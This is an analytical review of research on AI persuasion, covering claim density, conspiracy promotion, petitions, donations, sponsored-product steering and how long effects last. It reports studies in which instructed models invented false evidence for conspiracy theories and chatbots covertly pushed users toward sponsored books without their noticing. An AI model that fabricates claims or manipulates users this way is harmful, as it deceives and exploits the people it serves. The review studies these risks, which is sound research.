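Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words help mainly because they carry more information. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. The unlimited models made about 37 claims and the limited ones about 12. Persuadees who talked with a limited model rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, nearly 12 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much.

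The researchers also plotted the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, against the average effect for 13 groups of conversations, such as those with elite debaters or with a particular model. The R² was 0.89, so differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between groups. The 2025 study had found a similar pattern across its eight strategies, where each extra claim went with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The average correlation was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true value could have been almost anything above zero.

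The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it sounds because it describes only 13 averages. Averaging over hundreds of conversations mostly cancels out the differences between individual people, so even a weak influence can produce an almost perfect correlation. The number of claims might explain 89% of the variation between group averages but only 1% of the variation between individual persuadees. The groups also differed in many other ways. The models that made the most claims also wrote long messages and answered instantly, and any of these features could have produced the same correlation.

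The speed and length limit provides stronger evidence. Persuadees were randomly assigned to a model with or without the limit, and the models were otherwise the same, so the limit must have caused the 4.2-point drop. But the limit shortened the messages, delayed them and removed two thirds of the claims, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from having fewer claims. In a separate analysis, persuasion was more closely linked to the number of claims than to the number of words, which supports the claims explanation but doesn't prove it.

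In the same data, the limited models made 12 claims per conversation but were no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who made far fewer. The debaters made 1.6 more claims than before, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. This fits poorly with the idea that the number of claims alone determines persuasiveness. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or perhaps people have some other advantage that makes up for having fewer facts.

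Chen, Kalla and Le provide further evidence that more facts do not always persuade more people. They had GPT-5.2 rate how heavily models used each of ten strategies in 4,790 conversations. The use of named sources and numbers was not linked to how much the person's view changed. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone their state representative, had the strongest positive link, and directly rebutting the person's position had the strongest negative link.

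These links have the same problem as the ones between guilt and donations in Persuasion for Good: the person's views may affect what the model says. A model is likely to suggest phoning a representative after someone has changed their mind, and it has more to rebut when someone hasn't. The rating for sources and numbers also doesn't count claims. A better experiment would fix the length and speed of the messages and randomly vary only how many claims they contain. Until someone runs it, we should treat the models' greater output as the established cause of their lead and the number of claims as the most plausible explanation of why output matters.

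### Whether the claims have to be true

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a persuader who can invent them has an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted the effect better (R² of 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (0.75). The people being persuaded were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

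A model's accuracy can fall even when it isn't told to lie. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the election experiments, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia.

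*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were classed as false. A model then argued for or against the theory each person had named. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

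| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | -12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | -12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | -11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | -17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | -25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | -18.5 |

Costello and colleagues ran the experiments without a control group because people in earlier studies who chatted about something else barely changed their beliefs. Random assignment still makes the difference between the two columns a causal effect. For the first model, arguing for the theory instead of against it raised belief by 25.7 points. Splitting that difference into a rise and a fall requires assuming that beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same.

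On average, GPT-4o could raise belief in a mostly false theory about as easily as lower it. However, with safeguards removed, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, but only 7% when it argued for it. People rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against it. They had chosen theories they found half believable, so they were already prepared to hear arguments in favor.

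OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference, since GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Adding an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 and left the effect of arguing against theories about the same. Part of the reduction came from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

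Costello and colleagues' figures suggest that weaker arguments contributed at least as much to the reduction as these refusals did, though the researchers attribute it largely to the refusals. In the conversations where the model complied, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard version's. Weaker arguments would then account for about 4 points of the loss, and refusals for the remaining 3. This split is rough because the model may have refused more often on the most absurd theories.

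Even when its claims were accurate, the model could do harm by selecting true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which the paper calls paltering. Fact-checkers would struggle with this because each claim is correct.

The last four-model experiment explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. When arguing for the theories, Gemini made false claims 89% of the time, Grok 82% and Claude 41%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14.0 points even among people assigned to hear the case for them. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that largely refuses to argue for the theories, though the developers of the other three had not done so.

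People who had heard a case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims they had been told. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started. This is encouraging, but people misled outside an experiment rarely get a correction like this one, which came immediately, addressed each false claim and included an admission that the first model had misled them.

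Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the share who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by only about 9 points with Claude or Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they tell a researcher they believe. Nobody posted anything, so these results measure only intentions.

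### Personal details add little

The fear that models will tailor arguments to each person's profile has motivated much of this research, including Persuasion for Good. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models each person's initial rating and their explanation of it. For some methods, they added nine details such as age, gender and party. The effect was 8.5 points without personalisation and 0.43 points larger with it (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). None of the methods they tried added more than one point.

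A smaller and better-known experiment, by Salvi and colleagues, seemed to show a much larger effect. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* reports that GPT-4, when given personal information about its human opponents, beat them in 64.4% of debates with a clear result. It also reports an 81% increase in the odds of changing opinions, which appears to be the same result, since odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are 1.81 times even odds. Without the personal information, GPT-4 had no substantial advantage.

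The larger study deserves more weight on this point because it covered many more people, issues and models. A small effect is also plausible, because in any conversation people explain what they think and why, and the model can respond to that without a profile. Extra details about age or party may add little.

### Do people argue back less against a machine?

People might also be persuaded more easily because they behave differently with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial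 opinion.

People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants described AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having a fixed one. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind, and that they become more open to its view because they spend less effort defending their own.

The label was assigned at random, so the experiments are good evidence that it affected both behaviours. They are weaker evidence that one behaviour caused the other, since people who find an argument convincing also have less to say against it. The topic was also when to exercise, on which few people have much of a position to defend.

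Tormala and Lu found a similar effect for written messages. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more receptive to opposing views when told that these came from AI. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. Niu and colleagues found the opposite for fundraising letters, where disclosing the use of AI eliminated the increase in donations. Seeming impartial may help more when arguing about policy than when asking for sympathy.

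Other evidence suggests that the label often matters little. PsyPost reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as an AI. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, but FBK Magazine notes that they may have decided it was an AI because they lost the argument.

The slowed-down models may also have lost some of their lead because persuadees argued with them more, rather than because they gave fewer facts. Persuadees rated them 7.5 points more humanlike than the unlimited models, and people may argue harder against someone they take for human. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask persuadees what they thought their partner was, so we can't rule this out from their data. Randomly varying both the models' speed and what persuadees are told about their partner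 would separate the two explanations.

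## Whether changed views lead to changed actions

Campaigns and charities usually care more about what people do than about what they think, so they need to know whether results on views predict results on actions. Models that change views might also change actions on average, but that wouldn't show that the model or instruction that changes views most also changes actions most. A campaign assumes this stronger claim if it tests ten chatbots in a survey and uses the one that changed views most to collect signatures.

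### The petition experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues tested both claims in their petition study, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950. Each used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty, the voting system and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it on a seven-point scale, chatted with a model for about seven minutes, then rated both again. About a fifth of participants, the control group, chatted about fluoride or another neutral topic.

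The researchers counted participants as having signed a petition only if they opened a form, entered their first name, last name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation, and pressed the button to sign. Participants could stop at any point. The names went to the real petitions. Someone could still have typed a false name, but completing the form is a much stricter test than asking people whether they would sign.

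| Effect compared with the control group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks in an effort task (out of 100) | +2.3 | Not measured |

In the second row, participants chose which charity should get money set aside for donation, so the choice cost them nothing. The donations came out of their own bonuses, which the researchers randomly set at 50p, £1, £2 or £4. People who had talked with a persuasive model gave 8p more on average, or 12p more when the bonus was £2 or £4.

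In the effort task, each click earned 3p for the organisation, so the extra 2.3 clicks were worth about 7p. This is the weakest of the four results because it is no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition.

The effect on petition signing rose by about 7 points between the experiments. The second experiment used newer models, two different petitions and a new set of instructions. One instruction, to give facts about the issue, appeared in both, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16. So more than half of the rise would probably have happened without the new instructions.

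Hackenburg and colleagues also compared their results with other randomised experiments on petitions. The effects of their conversations with models were comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and messaging campaigns, and in many cases larger. However, the earlier experiments varied a great deal, and in this one the researchers paid people to stay and chat. The evidence still clearly supports the weaker claim that conversations with models changed views and also got people to act.

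### Whether the same conversations do best at both

To test the stronger claim, Hackenburg and colleagues compared different versions of the conversation. The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. For each version, the researchers estimated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or almost zero. The second experiment had eight versions, one for each persuasion strategy, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The researchers thought of this analysis after the first experiment but publicly committed to it before the second, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance pattern.

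These correlations compare versions of the conversation, not individual people, so someone who came to support a petition may still have been more likely to sign it. Suppose one version raises support by 0.2 standard deviations and another by 0.1, but both raise signing by 13 points. Within each version, the people who changed their minds might still sign more often than the rest.

Fifteen versions are also very few for estimating a correlation, and eight are fewer still. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r among n pairs comes from

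arctanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

with the two ends then converted back using tanh. For the first experiment this gives a range from about −0.47 to 0.55, and for the second from −0.60 to 0.79. At 0.79, a survey would be a good guide to which strategy collects most signatures. At −0.60, it would usually point to the wrong one. The data can't rule out either, so "no evidence of a correlation", which is how Hackenburg and colleagues put it, is accurate, and "no correlation" would go too far. Their title for the relevant figure, which calls the effects "uncorrelated", is less careful than their text.

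The versions also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect. In the second experiment, effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so the worst strategy achieved about two thirds as much as the best. Effects on support varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. When the true effects on signing are so close together, chance errors make up more of the differences between the estimates, and this pulls any correlation towards zero.

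The test for differences between the eight strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, and chance alone would give about 7 on average, so about a third of the variation in signing effects was probably noise. That would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 only modestly, to about 0.4. Noise was probably a bigger problem in the first experiment, where each version had only about 430 people and its estimated effect on signing could easily have been off by 4 or 5 points. If the true effects differed by only 2 or 3 points, the ranking would have been largely due to chance.

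*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021), by contrast, compared pairs of messages across 317 studies and found that their relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If that held for chatbots, a survey would be a reasonable way to choose between them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the paper among evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, which understates how far its main finding points the other way.

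Both results could be right. O'Keefe's draws on far more studies, but they predate conversations with current language models. The petition study tested those conversations directly, but its intervals are wide enough to include a fairly strong positive correlation. A campaign with money at stake should measure signatures if it can. Otherwise, a survey is probably better than guessing, though nobody has shown that surveys predict what people do after talking to a chatbot.

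### Facts about the issue

The best evidence that views and actions respond to different things comes from how much people said they had learned. In the first experiment, versions of the conversation that people said taught them more also raised support more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and the effect on signing was −0.15. The second experiment's correlations were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16.

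This comparison is more convincing than the near-zero correlation between support and signing. With 15 versions, the interval around −0.15 runs from about −0.61 to 0.39, so the data rule out a link between learning and signing anywhere near as strong as the one between learning and support. Noise in the signing figures could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The randomly assigned instructions showed the same pattern. In the first experiment, telling models to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for an instruction chosen at random from 200 others. Signing rose by 12 points with the first instruction and 13 with the second. Filling a conversation with claims, which is associated with larger changes in attitude, therefore gave no advantage in getting signatures.

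The second experiment compared this instruction with seven alternatives, most of which Hackenburg and colleagues took from research on how to get people to act.

| Strategy | What the model does | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Chooses freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helps the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Leads the person from shared values to a pledge, in small steps | 20.6 |
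| Emotional activation | Stirs empathy or outrage with vivid images of injustice | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describes the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Asks the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact efficacy | Gives evidence of what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
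| Issue information | Gives facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

The four middle strategies must average about 19 points, given the overall effect of 19.7. The combined strategy did best, but its lead over implementation intentions is well within the margin of error, which is about 4 points for a comparison between two strategies. Its 7.5-point lead over issue information, or 75 more signatures per 1,000 people, is harder to attribute to chance.

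Of the eight strategies, issue information changed attitudes the most but gained the fewest signatures. A campaign that used attitude surveys to choose its strategy would have picked this one, and would still have gained 162 signatures per 1,000 people. Choosing the wrong strategy loses far fewer signatures than not having the conversation at all. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to using models this way may be getting people to talk to them.

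The eight approaches had surprisingly similar effects, given how different they were. Most of the effect may have come from something they shared, such as the request to sign. Neither experiment had a group that received only the request.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as supporters if they had rated their agreement with the petition above 5 out of 7 before the chat. The chats changed attitudes mainly among non-supporters and actions mainly among supporters. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree with you to act.

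An invented example shows how this could separate the effect on views from the effect on actions. Suppose a chatbot talks to 500 supporters of a petition and 500 other people. The share of supporters who sign rises from 40% to 64%, but their views hardly change because they already agreed. Among the others, average support rises by half a point out of 7, and the share who sign rises from 5% to 9%. The chatbot has gained 140 signatures, 120 of them from people whose views hardly changed.

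Now suppose the campaign switches to a chatbot that is twice as good at changing the minds of non-supporters. Average support rises much further, but many of these people have only moved from 2 to 3 out of 7 and still oppose the petition, so the campaign gets few extra signatures. If real conversations work like this, we would expect little correlation between effects on support and effects on signing.

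Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' attitudes looked unchanged only because someone who starts at 7 out of 7 can't move any higher, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. But they describe the analysis as exploratory, and comparing groups in this way needs many more people than estimating an overall effect, so the analysis is worth repeating.

These experiments are better evidence that models can get people to act on opinions they already hold than that models can change those opinions. The rise of 19.7 points in signatures therefore does not mean that the models turned a fifth of people into supporters. The distinction may not matter to a campaign, because signatures count whether or not the signers changed their minds. It matters more to anyone worried that models could swing public opinion. Getting people to act on existing opinions could still be politically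 important if one side has better models or uses them more.

*Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025) proposes more generally that strategies aimed at beliefs, attitudes or behaviour each have the most effect on the outcome they target, though prior beliefs that conflict with the message can alter this. The chapter illustrates the proposal with hypothetical effects. The petition study fits it fairly well, since planning and pledges were more effective than issue facts at getting signatures but less effective at changing attitudes.

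### Facts about what an action achieves

The £1 donation experiment seems to contradict this. In it, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to give people concrete facts, and Claude raised far more money than professional canvassers did.

Those facts were about what a gift achieves rather than the issue itself. In a conversation about child poverty, a fact about the issue might be how many children are poor, or what a benefit rule does to their families. For a petition, a fact about impact might be how an earlier petition changed a law. Someone can accept every fact about the issue and still see no point in signing, and facts about impact address this doubt directly. Facts about the issue might even discourage people by making the problem look too big for one person to affect.

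The two experiments don't conflict, but they don't prove that impact facts work especially well. In the petition study, the effect of these facts on signing was an unremarkable 16.2 to 20.6 points, and the donation experiment tested no other strategy. Donors also have more reason than signers to ask what their contribution achieves, because they are paying for it. An experiment that randomly assigned the two kinds of fact and measured both signatures and donations would settle the question.

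### When the action costs money

Signing a petition is free, and changed views may lead to free actions more easily than to costly ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs, a free action and a costly one in the same people. The Google DeepMind researchers ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

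In the experiments on public policy, one group read cards that favoured one side, a second chatted with a model that argued for one side, and a third chatted with a model that was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Afterwards, participants could agree to sign an anonymous petition and could donate part of a bonus of about $3 or £3 to a campaigning non-profit. The researchers had invented the non-profits, but participants didn't know this until the end. The three groups differed significantly in how their beliefs changed and in how many agreed to sign, but not in how many donated.

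We would expect this if people are easier to talk into opinions and signatures than into giving money. But the cards also contained arguments, so the result shows only that chatting was not clearly better than reading at producing donations. The study's design also links the results for beliefs and signing. Each participant saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and Akbulut and colleagues counted signatures on petitions for the model's side. A model that persuaded more people would therefore have had more potential signers, even if it had no other effect on their willingness to sign.

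Finding a conversation partner convincing doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The model's advice seemed more convincing than a human's, but participants gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking with GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking with another participant and £30.40 after no conversation. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

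In this study, the model was instructed to discuss the decision, not to raise money. In 87% of conversations, it endorsed what people were already inclined to do. The amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as those the human advisers suggested. The study is therefore poor evidence that models can't get people to donate.

### Choosing what to buy

Shopping is a more ordinary action, and companies have an obvious reason to influence it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Behind the scenes, the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

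| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to pick them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who picked a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The five models tested were about equally persuasive. Fewer than a quarter of the people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias. Labels did not significantly reduce the effect, though the margin of error does not rule out a reduction of up to about 12 points.

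The effect is larger than the one on signatures, but the task was also easier because everyone had to pick a book, and the chatbot only had to influence which one. This is closer to the experiment in which White and colleagues had people split a dollar between two charities than to persuading someone to give their own money.

Salvi and colleagues then offered people $1 instead of their chosen book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers take this to mean that the chatbot had created real conviction, because people would have given up books they didn't want. However, the books cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every group preferred the dollar. They evidently didn't care much which book they got, which probably made their choices easy to change.

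Still, the persuasion had an effect even after the offer. If people kept about 35% of books, whether sponsored or not, then 21 in 100 people would have kept a sponsored book after talking with the persuasive chatbot, compared with 8 in 100 after using the search page. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot. Nobody spent their own money, so we can't tell from the experiment how many extra books a shop would sell.

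### A request from a trusted stranger

In romance scams, criminals build an online relationship over weeks or months before asking the victim for money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated such a relationship. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a person and an AI, believing both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers reported trusting the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the person's.

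With 22 volunteers, those percentages amount to ten people and four, a difference of six. The AI recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, and some volunteers may just have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have far more practice.

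Trust and compliance rose together in this study, unlike support and signing in the petition study. But comparing two partners can't show that trust caused the compliance. The volunteers also sent the AI most of their messages, so they may have installed its app because they had spent more time with it. And installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending a stranger your savings, which is what matters in a real scam.

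## How long the effects last, and what happens outside experiments

For most of the effects described so far, researchers paid people to have the conversation and measured the effect within minutes of it. But a chatbot can help a political campaign only if voters talk to it and their new opinions last until election day.

### After a month

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues surveyed participants again one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. The conversations had initially moved attitudes by about 9 points out of 100, and between 36% and 42% of that effect remained, or 3 to 4 points.

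In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked 5,198 people whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees and other help with the cost of college. Some people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the lower fees, and others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher did the same. The control group watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, about two thirds of the participants (3,412) answered the questions again.

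| Effect on support (five-point scale) | Straight after | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 |
| Teacher's video | 0.349 | 0.196 |

The effects of the conversation and the video both shrank to a little over half their original size, so the conversation's effect lasted no better than the video's. When the researchers instead counted the share of people who supported the lower fees, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, or 38% of the original. How well an effect lasts therefore depends partly on how it is measured. Someone who moves from "disagree" to "agree" and then back to neutral has kept half of the change on the scale but no longer counts as a supporter.

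Changes in factual beliefs may last longer. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, a reduction that was still there two months later. This may be because a fact that disproves a theory stays persuasive for as long as the person remembers it, while an argument for a policy competes with later arguments against it.

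### After ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the persuadees from their comparison of models with experts to a follow-up survey. For the three studies of policy issues, people gave their views again five to ten months after the conversation (median ten). The immediate effects below are for the same conversations the follow-up covered.

| Effect on views (points out of 100) | Straight after | At the follow-up | 95% confidence interval at the follow-up |
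|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | -1.1 to 1.9 |
| Models' lead | About 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

About a seventh of the models' effect remained. A campaign would therefore get most of the benefit if it used a chatbot the day before a vote, but very little if it used one the previous winter.

The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then much more slowly. If it shrank by the same proportion every month, the share left after t months would be

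rᵗ

where r is the share left after one month. Taking r as 0.39, the middle of the 2025 range, the share left after ten months would be 0.39¹⁰, or less than one part in 10,000. The 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. The actual estimate was 1.9 points, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was 0.4. The two studies used different models and issues, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most people probably forget most of the conversation within weeks, while a small part of the change sticks.

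Of the roughly 4,055 persuadees in these three studies, 2,782 (69%) came back. People who had talked with models were as likely to return as those who had talked with humans, and the models' lead remained in statistical checks for the effect of dropouts. But people who still answer surveys for the same researchers after ten months may be unusual in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, so they had not committed to its analysis in advance.

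The models had a larger initial effect than the human persuaders, and 14% of it remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. This difference is not good evidence that people remember a model's arguments for longer. If 14% of the humans' effect had also remained, it would have been about 1 point, which is well within their margin of error.

The 1.9 points that lasted are unlikely to come from participants trying to please the researchers. The other 11 points may have been a real but temporary change of mind, or some of them may have been politeness, and the follow-up results don't show which.

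### A second donation

Persuadees from the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude gave 1.4p more than those who had talked with canvassers (95% confidence interval -2.2p to 5.0p). Neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

The follow-up could have missed a small lasting effect. Claude's original lead over the canvassers was 14.7p. If it had faded as much as the models' effect on views did, about 2p would have remained, and the follow-up was too small to distinguish 2p from zero. Its results do make it unlikely that more than about a third of the lead survived. The comparison with the control group is even less informative, because that group had only 341 people in the original experiment.

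A fading effect also matters less for donations than for opinions. Save the Children keeps the money from the first conversation even if the donor's views later change, and a charity that wants another gift can ask again. The follow-up tested whether a ten-minute chat had made people more generous months later, when nobody was asking them to give, which is a lot to expect. Some of the original donors may also have felt they had done their share.

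### Eight weeks with a chatbot

The effect of one conversation may fade, but people who use a chatbot every day have many conversations with it. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, since repetition might sustain the effects or add to them.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports the most direct test so far. In this preregistered field experiment, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

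- a custom-built chatbot that quietly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation that openly tried to persuade the person

Eight weeks of subtle persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

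The small effect could mean that the topic rarely came up, or that the chatbot's quiet arguments were weak. If the chatbot influenced only the people who raised the topic, then

average effect = share of people who raised the topic × effect on those people

and an average of 0.034 fits very different situations.

| Share who raised the topic | Effect on those people (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
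| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.068 |
| 25% | 0.136 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

In the first row, quiet persuasion reaches everyone but is about a tenth as strong as open persuasion. In the last row, it is almost as strong but reaches only one person in ten. Most people probably don't discuss any given economic policy with a chatbot very often, so low exposure is likely a large part of the explanation, but we can't establish this from the average alone.

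Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This holds for a chatbot that waits for users to raise its topic, whether the problem was too little exposure or the weakness of quiet arguments. The explanation matters more for what a determined company or government could do next. A chatbot's owner could have it raise the topic itself, or slant its answers on 50 topics instead of one, but neither change would help much if quiet arguments are weak.

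Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two effects. If the three groups were equal in size and attitudes were as stable as in the earlier example (a correlation of 0.8), the margin of error on each effect would be about 0.05 standard deviations. The quiet effect could then be anywhere from zero to twice the estimate, which is still far below 0.36.

Timing may explain some of this difference. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than the effects of arguments made in the first week or two. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36–42% of the initial effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect had faded that much, it would still have been 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, about four times the effect of eight weeks of quiet persuasion.

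A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. A shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million users is a net change of 100,000 people, and the company that owns a popular chatbot would not have to pay to reach them. But the shift would be only about a twentieth as large as the one produced by a single open conversation, and the company would be running a secret political campaign through its own product, which a leak or a researcher could expose.

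Commercial persuasion is more worrying, and Kalla's result gives little reassurance about it. People may use a chatbot for weeks without mentioning economic policy, but when they ask what to buy, they have raised the topic themselves. In the e-book experiment, where a persuasive chatbot more than doubled the share of people choosing sponsored books, everyone had come to pick a book.

Chatbots might also pull people towards their own answers when nobody has instructed them to persuade. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, GPT-5.5 gave the entire £97 prize to charity in all 20 tests when the researchers asked it to decide. It suggested donating far less when it advised real people, because it adapted to what each person wanted. In this case, that prevented it from steering people, though a model that endorses whatever its users already think has other drawbacks.

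### How many people will start a conversation

A charity or campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot first has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues measured the cost of doing this by running adverts on Meta's platforms for conversations with a political chatbot. One advert offered nothing in return, and another offered $1. They compared the cost of recruiting people through these adverts with the cost of recruiting them through Prolific.

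| Recruitment | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert without payment | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advert offering $1 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | Not applicable | $2.39 | $48 |

The advert offering $1 reached 8,253 people. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two. Even with the payment, fewer than one person in a hundred had a conversation like those in the experiments. Most people scroll past most adverts, so many of the others may never have considered the offer. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

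The figures in the last column are based on an assumed lasting effect of 5 percentage points per conversation, as in the tuition experiment. The researchers estimate that ordinary video adverts cost $100 per persuaded voter. Simon cites the comparison as a sign that persuasion is now, "at least in theory, dirt cheap".

The cost comparison is very generous to chatbots because Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect in the real world, while adverts would keep only 1%. The 1% figure was the lowest answer they got when they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advert's effect in a survey experiment would carry over. The median answer was 14%. With that figure, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100. If chatbots also kept only 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530.

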